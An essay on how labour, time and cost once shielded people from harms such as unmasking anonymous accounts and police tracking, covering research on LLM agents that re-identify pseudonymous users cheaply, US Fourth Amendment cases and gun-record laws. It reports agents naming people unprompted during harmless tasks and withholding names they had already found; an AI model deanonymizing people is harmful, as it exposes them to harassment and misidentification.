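# Deliberately kept inefficiency as a safeguard when AI makes harmful acts cheap

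## How cost protects people, and what AI changes

Some harmful acts have been rare mainly because they took a lot of labour, time or money. Friction is the time, labour, money or attention that an act requires from the person who does it. Machines tend to remove friction, and people are usually glad. But lawmakers, courts and companies have sometimes kept friction they could have removed, or restored it after a machine removed it, because it protected someone. Examples of this preserved inefficiency include a rule that police need a warrant before they track a car and a cap on how many chats can receive a forwarded message.

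Identifying the person behind an anonymous account is a harm that the effort involved used to limit. People who write under a pseudonym let slip their city, their trade, a former employer, and the year they moved house, and a patient investigator could always put these details together. But the work took hours, and very few accounts mattered enough to anyone to justify it.

### What it now costs to name an account

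In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured what that work costs when AI does it. They used AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. A fair test is difficult because nobody can check a guess about someone who has stayed hidden, and unmasking pseudonymous users would harm them. So the researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and handles, then asked an agent to identify each person.

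The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The same team also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent identified 9 correctly and got 2 wrong. The researchers had no answer key this time, so they judged the matches by hand, and they warn that they cannot fully verify them.

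The 67% is surely too high for an ordinary pseudonymous account. People who post a link to their LinkedIn page are not trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most. They argue that the error rate should carry over to ordinary accounts better than the success rate, since a well-calibrated agent will decline to guess more often on harder profiles and need not make more wrong guesses. That is plausible, but they have not measured it. They did measure the effect of pool size. When the task was to pick the right Hacker News account out of a known pool, the share of people found fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

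In a later test, the correct identities were known from the start. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had identified themselves on Reddit. They then ran fifteen AI set-ups on the interviews. The five best identified 47% to 48% of the people, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Masking names with a standard tool did not help much. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, at least one still succeeded on 85% after masking, usually because ordinary phrases about a role, a project and a span of years gave the person away. These were again people with a visible public life, and Wen and Li caution against treating their numbers as the risk for the whole population.

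Lermen and colleagues think AI mostly changed the cost of identifying people, since a skilled investigator would also spot the clues their agents used. Older software could not do the job on free text. In the matching task, it found 0.1% of people at the strictest accuracy setting, while the language models found 45%. The gap is smaller where the data were already tidy. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had agents re-identify people from very sparse film ratings, and the agents reached 79%, compared with 56% for a classical matching method. So the cost of human attention used to protect people who wrote in ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues call this practical obscurity, a term from American disputes over criminal records.

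### A simple model of cost

Suppose people do something when it is worth more to them than it costs. If each target costs c, a budget of B covers B/c targets.

Suppose someone has $3,000 to spend on unmasking accounts. At $300 each, perhaps the price of a day of a hired investigator's time, the money covers 10 people, while at $3 each it covers 1,000. The $300 is an assumption, but the $3 is within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid.

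When unmasking an account gets cheaper, people who already did it can target more victims, and people who didn't do it before start. At $300, nobody unmasks an account unless the name is worth more than $300 to them. A restaurant owner who would pay $20 to learn who wrote a nasty review does nothing at that price, but goes ahead if it falls to $3.

More attempts produce more wrong names as well as more correct ones. At the rates in the Hacker News test, which are generous, 1,000 attempts would give about 670 correct names and about 74 wrong ones. Ten attempts would give less than one wrong name on average. Wrong names matter because an angry person may act on them. When the agents in Wen and Li's study had the right person among their search results but settled on somebody else, about four in five of those answers named a specific innocent person.

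The model is incomplete because it relies on the assumptions that people who do harm weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and that a name keeps its value when everybody can buy one. It is also little help in understanding a stalker who has one target and would have paid $300 anyway, because the cost never gave that victim much protection.

### Volume, selection and refusal

The need for costly labour has protected people from harmful acts in three ways. It limits how many people anyone can harm (volume). It forces those who would do harm to choose whom to target (selection). And it makes them rely on helpers, who can say no (refusal).

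Automated enforcement could produce far more speeding tickets than police officers do. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment estimating how many tickets a driver would get if a machine checked their speed continuously and issued one for each violation. A typical driver could collect more than 500 in a one-hour trip. The route was an ordinary commute with at most two police cars on any day, and often none. The speed limit was the same under either kind of enforcement, but legislators had set it on the assumption that enforcement requires officers, who are few.

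Because there are few officers, they also have to choose which offences to pursue. They go after the ones that matter most, and each officer has a private threshold for what counts as too fast. The person with $3,000 has to choose too. If that money buys only ten searches, they need a reason for each, but if it buys a thousand, they can search first and look for reasons afterwards. In some cases, nobody now makes a choice at all. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked people to their real identities during harmless tasks, without being asked.

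An officer's discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Hartzog and colleagues concede that automated decisions can reduce biased enforcement because they are more consistent. Whether human choice protects people depends a good deal on who is choosing and who can check the choice afterwards.

Refusal is harder to measure. A large operation needs clerks, drivers and analysts, and any of them may balk, ask an awkward question or go to a newspaper. Hartzog and colleagues want automated policing to "preserve ethical actors, inefficiency and all". AI models sometimes refuse too. In the test on the 33 scientists, 22 attempts ended in a refusal or without a name. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, average success on their sample fell from 75% to 22%. But the effect varied widely. Success fell to zero in two set-ups and rose slightly in another. In 37% of the cases where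 an agent withheld the name, it had already found it. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also leave the instruction out, which gives them more control than an employer has over a clerk's conscience.

A rule that restores one of these effects may not restore the others. A daily cap on searches brings the number of searches back down, but a user can still search for anyone, with nobody there to object. Requiring an official to approve each search brings back the chance of refusal, but only if the official sometimes refuses.

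### Theories of useful friction

Law, markets, social norms and physical barriers all restrain people. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, treats them as ways of making an act more burdensome. He calls the physical and technical barriers structural constraints. Some are explicit, such as a fence built or a file encrypted on purpose to keep others out. Others are latent and result from the limits of technology at the time. Surden's example in 2007 was secretly sequencing a stranger's DNA to learn which diseases they might get. Society could do without a rule against this while it took too many resources to do. Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court later made a similar point about police tracking, that the greatest protections of privacy had been practical.

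A structural constraint can be stronger than a law while it lasts, because most people never start an act that takes too much money or effort, whereas a law punishes the act only afterward, if at all. But the constraint can vanish quickly and without a vote. Surden compares this loss to the repeal of a privacy law without debate.

The cost model shows how much work then falls to the law. For a calculating offender, a law adds an expected penalty to the cost of an act: the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If the practical cost of unmasking someone falls from $300 to $3, the law has to supply the missing $297 to deter the same people. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of punishment, that means a fine of $29,700 for each person unmasked. (These are again illustrative numbers.)

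Surden concludes that when lawmakers step in after a cost has collapsed, they can say they are continuing an old protection, which is politically easier to defend than creating a new right. One objection is that society may never have relied on the cost and just never thought about the matter. Surden grants that it is often unclear whether lawmakers left something unregulated on purpose or by default. The history gives lawmakers a reason to look at the question, but they still have to decide whether the interest deserves protection.

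Surden mostly describes how such protections disappear. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes how engineers put them back, often without a regulator telling them to. One of its examples is the iPhone passcode. The fastest design would let people try codes as quickly as they can type. Apple's design allowed four wrong guesses without a delay, then imposed a wait of one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. An owner who occasionally mistypes the code hardly notices these delays, but they make it impractical for a thief to try thousands of codes.

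Two properties of the passcode delay matter for other cases. It affects people differently depending on what they do, so the phone's maker doesn't need to know in advance who is a thief. It is also adjustable, so the designers could choose any schedule of waits and make the tenth guess take far longer than the second. Ohm and Frankle think regulators should borrow the technique. They prefer to say "policy dial" where others say "lever", because a lever is either on or off.

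Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that inefficiency should be conserved across these stages. An agency that automates one stage should keep or add inefficiency in another. For example, if cameras detect every offence, people should decide which offences lead to a penalty. Wiretapping is an older example, in which technology would let police listen to a great many calls, but the effort of a required legal procedure limits how many they do listen to. The proposal is a rule of thumb, and an agency cannot use it to calculate how much human effort makes up for a given camera.

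In the United States, a government that requires friction online must contend with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that this is less of an obstacle than people suppose. American cities may ban megaphones in the middle of the night and require permits for marches. Because such rules limit when, where and how people speak but not what they say, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than the strict scrutiny that most rules fail. Frischmann and Benesch want courts to treat a compulsory pause before posting, or a question that checks whether users understand what they are agreeing to, in the same way. Their argument works only for content-neutral rules, and they say that a couple of their own bolder examples would probably fail even intermediate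 scrutiny. They also insist that friction is only a means, never an end. Frischmann dropped the term "friction-by-design" after Ohm persuaded them both that it sounded too much like "privacy-by-design", in which privacy is the goal.

These writers all tend to take one technology at a time. *Levels of Friction*, an essay by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), covers the whole range and sorts activities into levels from 0 to 6. Level 0 is automatic or subsidised, level 1 is legal and easy, and level 2 is available but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 run from risky or illegal acts to those like terrorism, which states will go to extreme lengths to prevent, and level 6 is physically impossible. Mowshowitz thinks the line between levels 1 and 2 matters enormously, although it has no legal meaning. His main example is American sports betting, which went from annoying to easy when it moved onto phones,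 after which participation rose sharply.

He argues that AI is now moving many activities, including lawsuits and job applications, from level 2 to level 1 or 0 at about the same time. Some of the friction this removes was "load bearing". For example, courts can cope with the number of lawsuits partly because suing is slow and expensive. The essay argues from examples and measures nothing, so it gives no basis for predicting how many institutions will fail, or which. But the timing is a serious concern, because a legislature that can repair one lost protection in a session may face dozens.

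### The objection that friction is blunt

Friction affects everyone who takes the step it slows, and most of them mean no harm. Behavioural economists call the worst of it "sludge", and scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the forms, queues and hours on hold that people face when claiming a benefit they are entitled to. The burden is heaviest for the poor, since an hour on hold may cost an hourly worker an hour's wages but only tries a salaried worker's patience. Rich and determined people get through, or hire somebody to do it for them.

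Most people who defend friction accept that it has drawbacks. Mowshowitz's first principle is that more friction is bad by default, and much of his essay argues for removing it from useful activities such as building homes. Ohm and Frankle call waste a hallmark of their method, and cite an estimate that captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, take up 150,000 hours a day. Surden observes that structural constraints are over-inclusive, meaning they block harmless and even valuable acts along with the bad ones. The labour of unmasking an account, for example, protected people who sent death threats as well as whistleblowers. It also didn't protect whistleblowers from governments, which could always afford to hire an investigator.

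Surden proposes a principle of "least constraint". When technology makes acts easier, society should work out which of them are harmful and restrain only those, rather than bring back the old difficulty for all of them. Ohm and Frankle imagine a rule that suggests how this might work. Any face-recognition service open to the public would have to wait four minutes before returning a name, a delay they liken to putting the server on Mars. A man who photographed a stranger on the street would get the name after the stranger had gone, while the delay would matter very little to someone sorting holiday pictures.

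Mowshowitz prefers charging people a fee to making them lose time, because somebody receives the fee but nobody gains from the lost time. Ohm and Frankle reply that a fee needs a collector. They discuss an old proposal to fight spam by making each computer do a small calculation before it sends an email. The calculation wastes electricity, but the recipient's computer can check it directly, whereas an email tax would need a central office through which all mail passes. A fee also burdens the poor more than the rich.

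Judging by the model, a flat charge is a poor safeguard in either form. At $3 per name, the person with $3,000 can search for 1,000 targets. Adding a charge of $1 per search only cuts that to 750. Getting it back down to 10 would take a charge of $297, which an honest user with one good reason to search would also have to pay. A cap of ten searches sets the same limit without charging the honest user, provided that one person cannot open a hundred accounts. Delays that grow with use, like the ones on the phone, work in a similar way. But all of these measures detect harm by its volume, so they do not stop a stalker with a single target, who looks exactly like an honest user. Only selection or refusal can help against him, and that requires someone to ask why he wants the name.

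Placing friction where harm occurs also assumes that we can identify where that is. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could reliably block the unmasking of anonymous accounts, because the task breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary work. They see somewhat more promise in the websites that host the posts, which could limit automated access to user data, watch for scraping and restrict bulk exports. Few ordinary readers would notice these limits, since few download posts by thousands of people.

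## Police tracking and the mosaic theory

Police need several people to follow a suspect all day without being noticed. For most of the twentieth century, this limited how many people they could follow. Tracking devices, and later phone records, removed that limit, and American judges have spent more than forty years deciding when police must get a warrant to use them. Several judges have cited the falling cost of surveillance as a reason to require one. In the latest decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), the US Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location records.

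### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. It does not restrict police actions that are neither searches nor seizures, and police need no reason for taking them. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant, except in cases such as emergencies. An officer applies to a magistrate, who may issue the warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must also specify what the officer may search.

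The warrant procedure adds friction that can restrain police in the ways costly labour did. Writing the application takes time, which limits the number of searches. The officer has to choose a target and give a reason, and the magistrate can refuse. So a lot depends on whether judges count a kind of tracking as a search.

To decide whether police had conducted a search, judges used to look mainly for a physical intrusion on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had conducted a search when they recorded a man's calls from a phone booth, even though they hadn't entered it. Under the test that grew out of the case, courts ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

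Under the Fourth Amendment, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they do in plain view or in information they hand to a business. The Supreme Court developed the second rule, called the third-party doctrine, in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. A car on a public road is in plain view, and a phone company knows roughly where its customers' phones are, so police could track almost anyone without a warrant if judges applied these rules strictly.

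### From a beeper to four weeks of GPS

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and followed its signal by car from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone along the road could have watched the same journey. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let the government watch any citizen around the clock. The justices answered that different principles might apply if police adopted "dragnet-type" practices. The beeper was poorly suited to such practices, since its signal carried only a few miles and officers had to stay within range.

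A GPS device can track a car without officers following it. In 2005, investigators attached one to a car used by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, DC, whom they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded the car's movements for 28 days. They had obtained a warrant, but it expired before they installed the device. When Jones appealed, the government relied on *Knotts*.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Jones in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which takes its name from a co-defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion introduced the mosaic theory, the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search. Ginsburg reasoned that a driver does not expose a whole month of trips to the public, because a stranger might see one trip but almost certainly won't see them all. A month's record can also show what no single trip does, such as that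 a man drinks heavily, goes to church every week or is cheating on his wife. The word "mosaic" came from the government's lawyers, who had used it in secrecy cases to justify withholding harmless-looking documents that an enemy might piece together.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The five-justice majority based this on the police physically attaching a GPS tracker to the car, which let them avoid the mosaic theory. But Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, agreed with him about that. So five justices accepted that tracking a car for long enough can be a search even if police never touch it.

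Alito argued that watching a car for four weeks used to require "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance", which police would have committed only to an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was tracking them for that long. Alito accepted that short-term tracking didn't violate this expectation. He declined to say exactly how long tracking could last before it did, only that police had exceeded the limit before the end of the fourth week.

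### What it cost to follow a car

Bankston and Soltani (2014) noted that Alito's argument depended on falling costs but that he gave no figures, so they supplied them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $50 per working hour. A covert tail through city streets takes about five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. With one agent per car and running costs of $5 per car per hour, the tail costs $275 an hour. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, which costs $200 in labour, plus a monthly service fee of about $40.

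Over four weeks (672 hours), the five-car tail would have cost $184,800 at $275 an hour. GPS tracking, at about $0.36 an hour, comes to about $242, so the tail would have cost more than 700 times as much.

| Method | Agents needed during tracking | Cost for one day | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tail with five cars | 5 | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | 2 | $2,720 | $70,760 |
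| GPS device | 0 | $240 | $240 |
| Phone company's tracking service (T-Mobile) | 0 | $100 | $2,800 |
| Phone company's tracking service (Sprint) | 0 | $30 | $30 |

The saving also let police watch more people at once. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following that many people covertly with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, even with no relief shifts, and the FBI employed 13,785.

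Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and police should need a warrant. A beeper made a four-week tail only 2.6 times cheaper, so its use in *Knotts* was not a search under this rule. GPS was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper, so its use in *Jones* was a search.

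Since they already knew how both cases had ended, the fit is weak evidence for the rule, and they concede that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule's result also still depends on how long the police track a car. Nearly all the cost of GPS tracking comes at the start, while a beeper costs about $105 for every hour of driving. On their figures, GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, so an officer who used GPS to track a car for one afternoon would pass the test.

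The test could also miss a slower decline in cost. It compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive inventions that each cut the cost to a fifth would both pass, although together they would cut it to a twenty-fifth. Still, the estimates support Alito's factual claim. Even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, GPS made a month of tracking far cheaper.

### Kerr's theory and his objections

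In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr offered a reason why a fall in the price of tracking should change what the Constitution requires. He argued that judges have long tried to keep the balance of power between police and suspects roughly where it was. They tighten the rules when a new tool helps police and loosen them when it helps criminals. Cars made it easy to escape with evidence, for example, so the Court let police search them without a warrant. The theory gives judges a reason to replace lost structural constraints, a task that Surden mostly assigns to lawmakers.

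In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Kerr urged judges to reject the theory. Judges had traditionally considered each police act separately and asked whether it was a search when it happened. Under the mosaic theory, an act that was lawful when police did it can become part of a search because of what they do later.

The mosaic theory seems hard for an officer to apply. If 28 days of tracking is long enough to count as a search, she needs to know whether ten days is too. She also needs to know which tools count, since a month of visits to the same street by a plain-clothes officer might reveal as much as a GPS device. Somebody also has to decide how to group the observations. Two days of GPS data in January, a stakeout in March and phone records held by another agency could be one mosaic or three separate investigations. If the twentieth day turns the tracking into a search,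 judges must decide whether to throw out the evidence from the first nineteen days.

Kerr also objected to resting the law on what people think police are likely to do, because most people don't know how common each kind of surveillance is. Bankston and Soltani's rule avoids this problem, as they say, by using prices instead of beliefs. But an officer can't tell from the rule how to treat several cheap tools combined on the same person.

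These difficulties are serious, but judges could reduce some of them by choosing a number of days and accepting that it is arbitrary. They could also restore the old balance without the mosaic theory, by requiring a warrant for any amount of a given type of record. The Supreme Court did something close to the first approach in 2018 and the second in 2026.

### Records of where everyone has been

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies at electronics shops obtained, without a warrant, phone company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The records covered 127 days and gave his approximate location about 101 times a day. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

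Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Alito's point that long pursuits had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He also declined to apply the third-party doctrine, because people can hardly live without a phone and do not in any ordinary sense choose to report their movements to the phone company.

Phone records changed when police have to choose a target, as well as what surveillance costs. Police must decide whom to follow before they attach a GPS device. Phone companies keep records on all their customers, so police can wait until they have a suspect and then look up where he was last month. A team of officers could not have provided that at any price unless they had already been following him, so comparing surveillance methods by hourly cost leaves out this difference.

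In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, extended the reasoning to aerial photographs. *Opinion and Order* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in a later case, describes the programme. Baltimore's police had hired a company whose planes photographed about 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day and kept the images for 45 days. People appeared as blurred dots, and police needed other information to identify them. A narrow majority of the Fourth Circuit's judges held that using the images without a warrant was unconstitutional. They accepted that an officer may tail someone for a while and that a security camera may film a street, but found that a record of everyone's daytime movements over 45 days went beyond what people could expect, even though the movements were outdoors.

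### Two hours of phone data

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police could not identify him from witnesses or camera footage, but he had seemed to be talking on a phone. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every phone that was inside a given area at a given time. These warrants usually went to Google because its Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes.

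Google gave police the data in three steps. It first gave them records, without names, for the 19 users found within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. It then gave them two hours of movements, inside and outside that area, for nine of those users, and finally the names of three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Six justices disagreed, although only five joined Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She wrote that the Supreme Court had "never understood" the Fourth Amendment to apply only once an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door just enough to see the hall rug has still searched the house, and a short wiretap is still a wiretap. Even a brief record can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. Kagan also asked how a time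 limit would work, and whether police who could take six hours of records without a warrant could take another six after a half-hour break.

She nevertheless repeated the cost argument from *Jones* and *Carpenter*, which seems to fit two hours of tracking badly. Police could always afford to follow someone for two hours, which costs $550 at Bankston and Soltani's rate. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, made the same objection and asked why digital tracking should invade privacy when following someone in person for the same time does not. He would have protected the records as Chatrie's personal property, because Google let Chatrie edit, export and delete them.

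Kagan answered that police choose the two hours with hindsight. Google's database could show them almost everywhere a user had been, and they could pick the part they wanted. She called this a "virtual panopticon" and thought that taking a small piece of it was more a convenience for the government than a limit on its power. To get the same information by older methods, officers would have had to follow all 19 people before the robbery happened.

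The mosaic theory therefore matters little for phone location records that police obtain from companies. Nobody has to count days or decide which observations to group together, so most of Kerr's questions no longer arise. But Kagan still relies on the idea behind the theory, because she protects a small part of the record based on what the whole could reveal. Her rule about quantity applies only where the Fourth Amendment already does. She distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. Someone who objects to cameras on public roads still has to argue that sightings that are not private individually become private when combined.

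Alito dissented. He had argued in *Jones* that long-term tracking was different because it used to be expensive, but he saw no reason to treat two hours of tracking the same way. He added that the search centred on a public place and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which about two-thirds of Google's account holders had not done. In his view, the majority now required a warrant whenever technology made location easy to obtain, and gave no principled reason to exempt bank records, purchase histories or web searches, which can reveal just as much. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

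The objection about bank records is strong. A month of card payments can reveal visits to a church, a clinic and a bar nearly as well as a month of location data, and the Court has kept its old rule for banks. I find Kagan's reply on voluntariness less persuasive than her point about hindsight, but it has some merit, because Google repeatedly urged users to switch the service on without making clear how often or how precisely it would record their location.

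 Many of them may not have known what they were agreeing to.

The Supreme Court left open whether the search was lawful and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether, at each of the three steps, the warrant showed probable cause and described the search precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the last two steps clearly failed, because officers chose which users to look at more closely without going back to the magistrate. Chatrie may lose anyway, because courts often admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective. Alito complained that the majority had therefore written an advisory opinion about an obsolete technique.

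The history of geofence warrants also suggests that requiring a warrant may not limit the number of searches much. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some of the resistance to police requests came from Google. Jackson noted that the police had at first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

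### Plate readers in Norfolk

Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Flock Safety supplies the cameras, and police can search the stored images by plate or by features such as a roof rack. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city, arguing that the system tracked them without a warrant. In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against them.

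Davis accepted that a network of cameras could become dense enough to violate the Fourth Amendment, but concluded that Norfolk's had not. The cameras stand in 75 clusters in a city of 66 square miles, and Davis compared the system to the Baltimore photographs covered by a black sheet with 75 holes in it. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed the two residents' cars about 475 and 325 times. In a typical 21-day storage period, they matched each full plate two or three times a day. On days with more than one match, the sightings were on average miles apart and 45 to 50 minutes apart. The phone records in *Carpenter* had 30 to 50 times as many data points per day.

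The residents replied that police could fill the gaps with other information, just as Baltimore's police had needed other information to identify the people who appeared as dots. Davis rejected this "jigsaw theory". He reasoned that the more work police must do to complete the picture, the less of it the cameras themselves record. On that reasoning, the remaining work is part of what keeps the system lawful. But that work can also become easier. The residents' experts had already shown that computer models could help reconstruct a driver's likely route, though Davis thought an estimated route was very different from a recorded one.

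Kerr's questions about grouping all arise here: how many cameras, over how many days, and combined with what else. Davis also gave some weight to a Virginia law, in force since July 2025, that restores friction by limiting storage to 21 days, restricting the purposes for which police may search, barring sharing with police outside the state and requiring audits.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) in April, before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supported them with a brief arguing that police can combine plate data with other records to infer who people are and who they know. The Policing Project, in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), asked the judges to consider what the technology can do. *Chatrie*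 helps that argument because Kagan also considered the database police could draw on, not just the data they took. It helps the city too, because she left *Knotts* in place for public roads.

Until recently, nearly every court had sided with the police, but judges are now divided. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search by a deputy who had looked up a passing car, apparently only because it had a California plate. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that the search returned a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and said the same kind of database provides only snapshots. The law professor Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, takes the recent cases as a sign that the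 cameras are unconstitutional, but that is too confident while trial judges are split. The question has also reached other appeals courts. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes a brief that two civil liberties groups filed in the Sixth Circuit in November.

In the Oklahoma search, the deputy could look up a month of someone's travels in a few seconds, so he had no need to choose a suspect first. Some of the response has come from voters and councils. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, according to Tokson, who also notes that defenders cite studies suggesting the cameras reduce car theft.

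### Data the government buys

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police used legal orders to make a company hand over records. Government agencies can also buy location data. Many phone apps collect it and pass it to brokers, who sell it to advertisers and other customers. In 2021, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought commercially.

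The argument for that position is that the agency compels nobody and buys only what any other buyer could. But the Supreme Court has now held twice that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location even when a company holds the records, and it is not obvious why paying the company should remove that expectation. The Court did not decide this question in *Chatrie*. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

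Buying data requires no application and no magistrate, so the main friction left is the price and the work of interpreting the data. Bankston and Soltani's estimates cover only the cost of collecting locations, not that work. In 2014 someone still had to read through the results, and in the Baltimore case the Fourth Circuit described drawing inferences from the images as labour-intensive. AI agents can now do much of this. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested linked scattered clues to a name for a few dollars, and a buyer could use similar agents on location records, browsing histories and public posts. Germany's constitutional court has limited how police may analyse data they already hold, but Fourth Amendment law mostly regulates how the government gets information and places far fewer limits on how the government uses it afterwards.

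This gap was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in early 2026. The department wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

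Department officials answered that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they had no interest in it. But they said a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to permit. Both sides could be sincere and still disagree, because no Supreme Court decision settles whether buying such records and combining them by machine is a search. If it isn't, a promise to obey the law does not rule out the practice. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also excluded mass domestic surveillance. Such limits depend on contracts, which the parties can change without approval from a judge or legislature.

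## Gun sale records that may not be searched by name

American courts have set few limits on how the government searches records it already holds, but Congress has set one for gun sales. In June 2025 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) held about 1.3 billion images of records from gun businesses that had closed. When police recover a gun, ATF staff may look through the images to find out who first bought it, but they may not search by name to find out which guns a person has bought. ATF stores the images without the digital text that a name search would need.

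### The laws against a gun registry

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires dealers to record every sale and keep the records on their premises. A federal form links the buyer's name to the gun's model and serial number. The government can ask a dealer about a particular gun, but the records stay scattered among the country's about 129,000 licensed gun businesses.

In 1978, ATF proposed that gun businesses report their sales to it every quarter. According to *Firearms Data* (2016), a Government Accountability Office audit, the reports would not have named the buyers. Opponents still feared that they would lead to gun registration. Congress responded by barring ATF, in its fiscal 1979 budget, from spending money on "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records. It renewed the ban every year and made it permanent in the fiscal 2012 budget by adding the word "hereafter".

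The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) lists three more bans:

- The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids any new rule that sets up a registration system for guns, gun owners or gun sales, or that moves dealers' records to government premises.
- The Brady Act of 1993, which created the background check that dealers' customers must pass, bars agencies from using those checks to build a registry, except of people who may not own guns.
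- Budget laws since fiscal 2004 have required the FBI to destroy identifying information about an approved buyer within 24 hours of telling the dealer that the sale can go ahead.

In 1996, Congress separately forbade ATF to spend money on electronically retrieving closed dealers' records "by name or personal identification code". It made this ban permanent too, in the fiscal 2012 budget.

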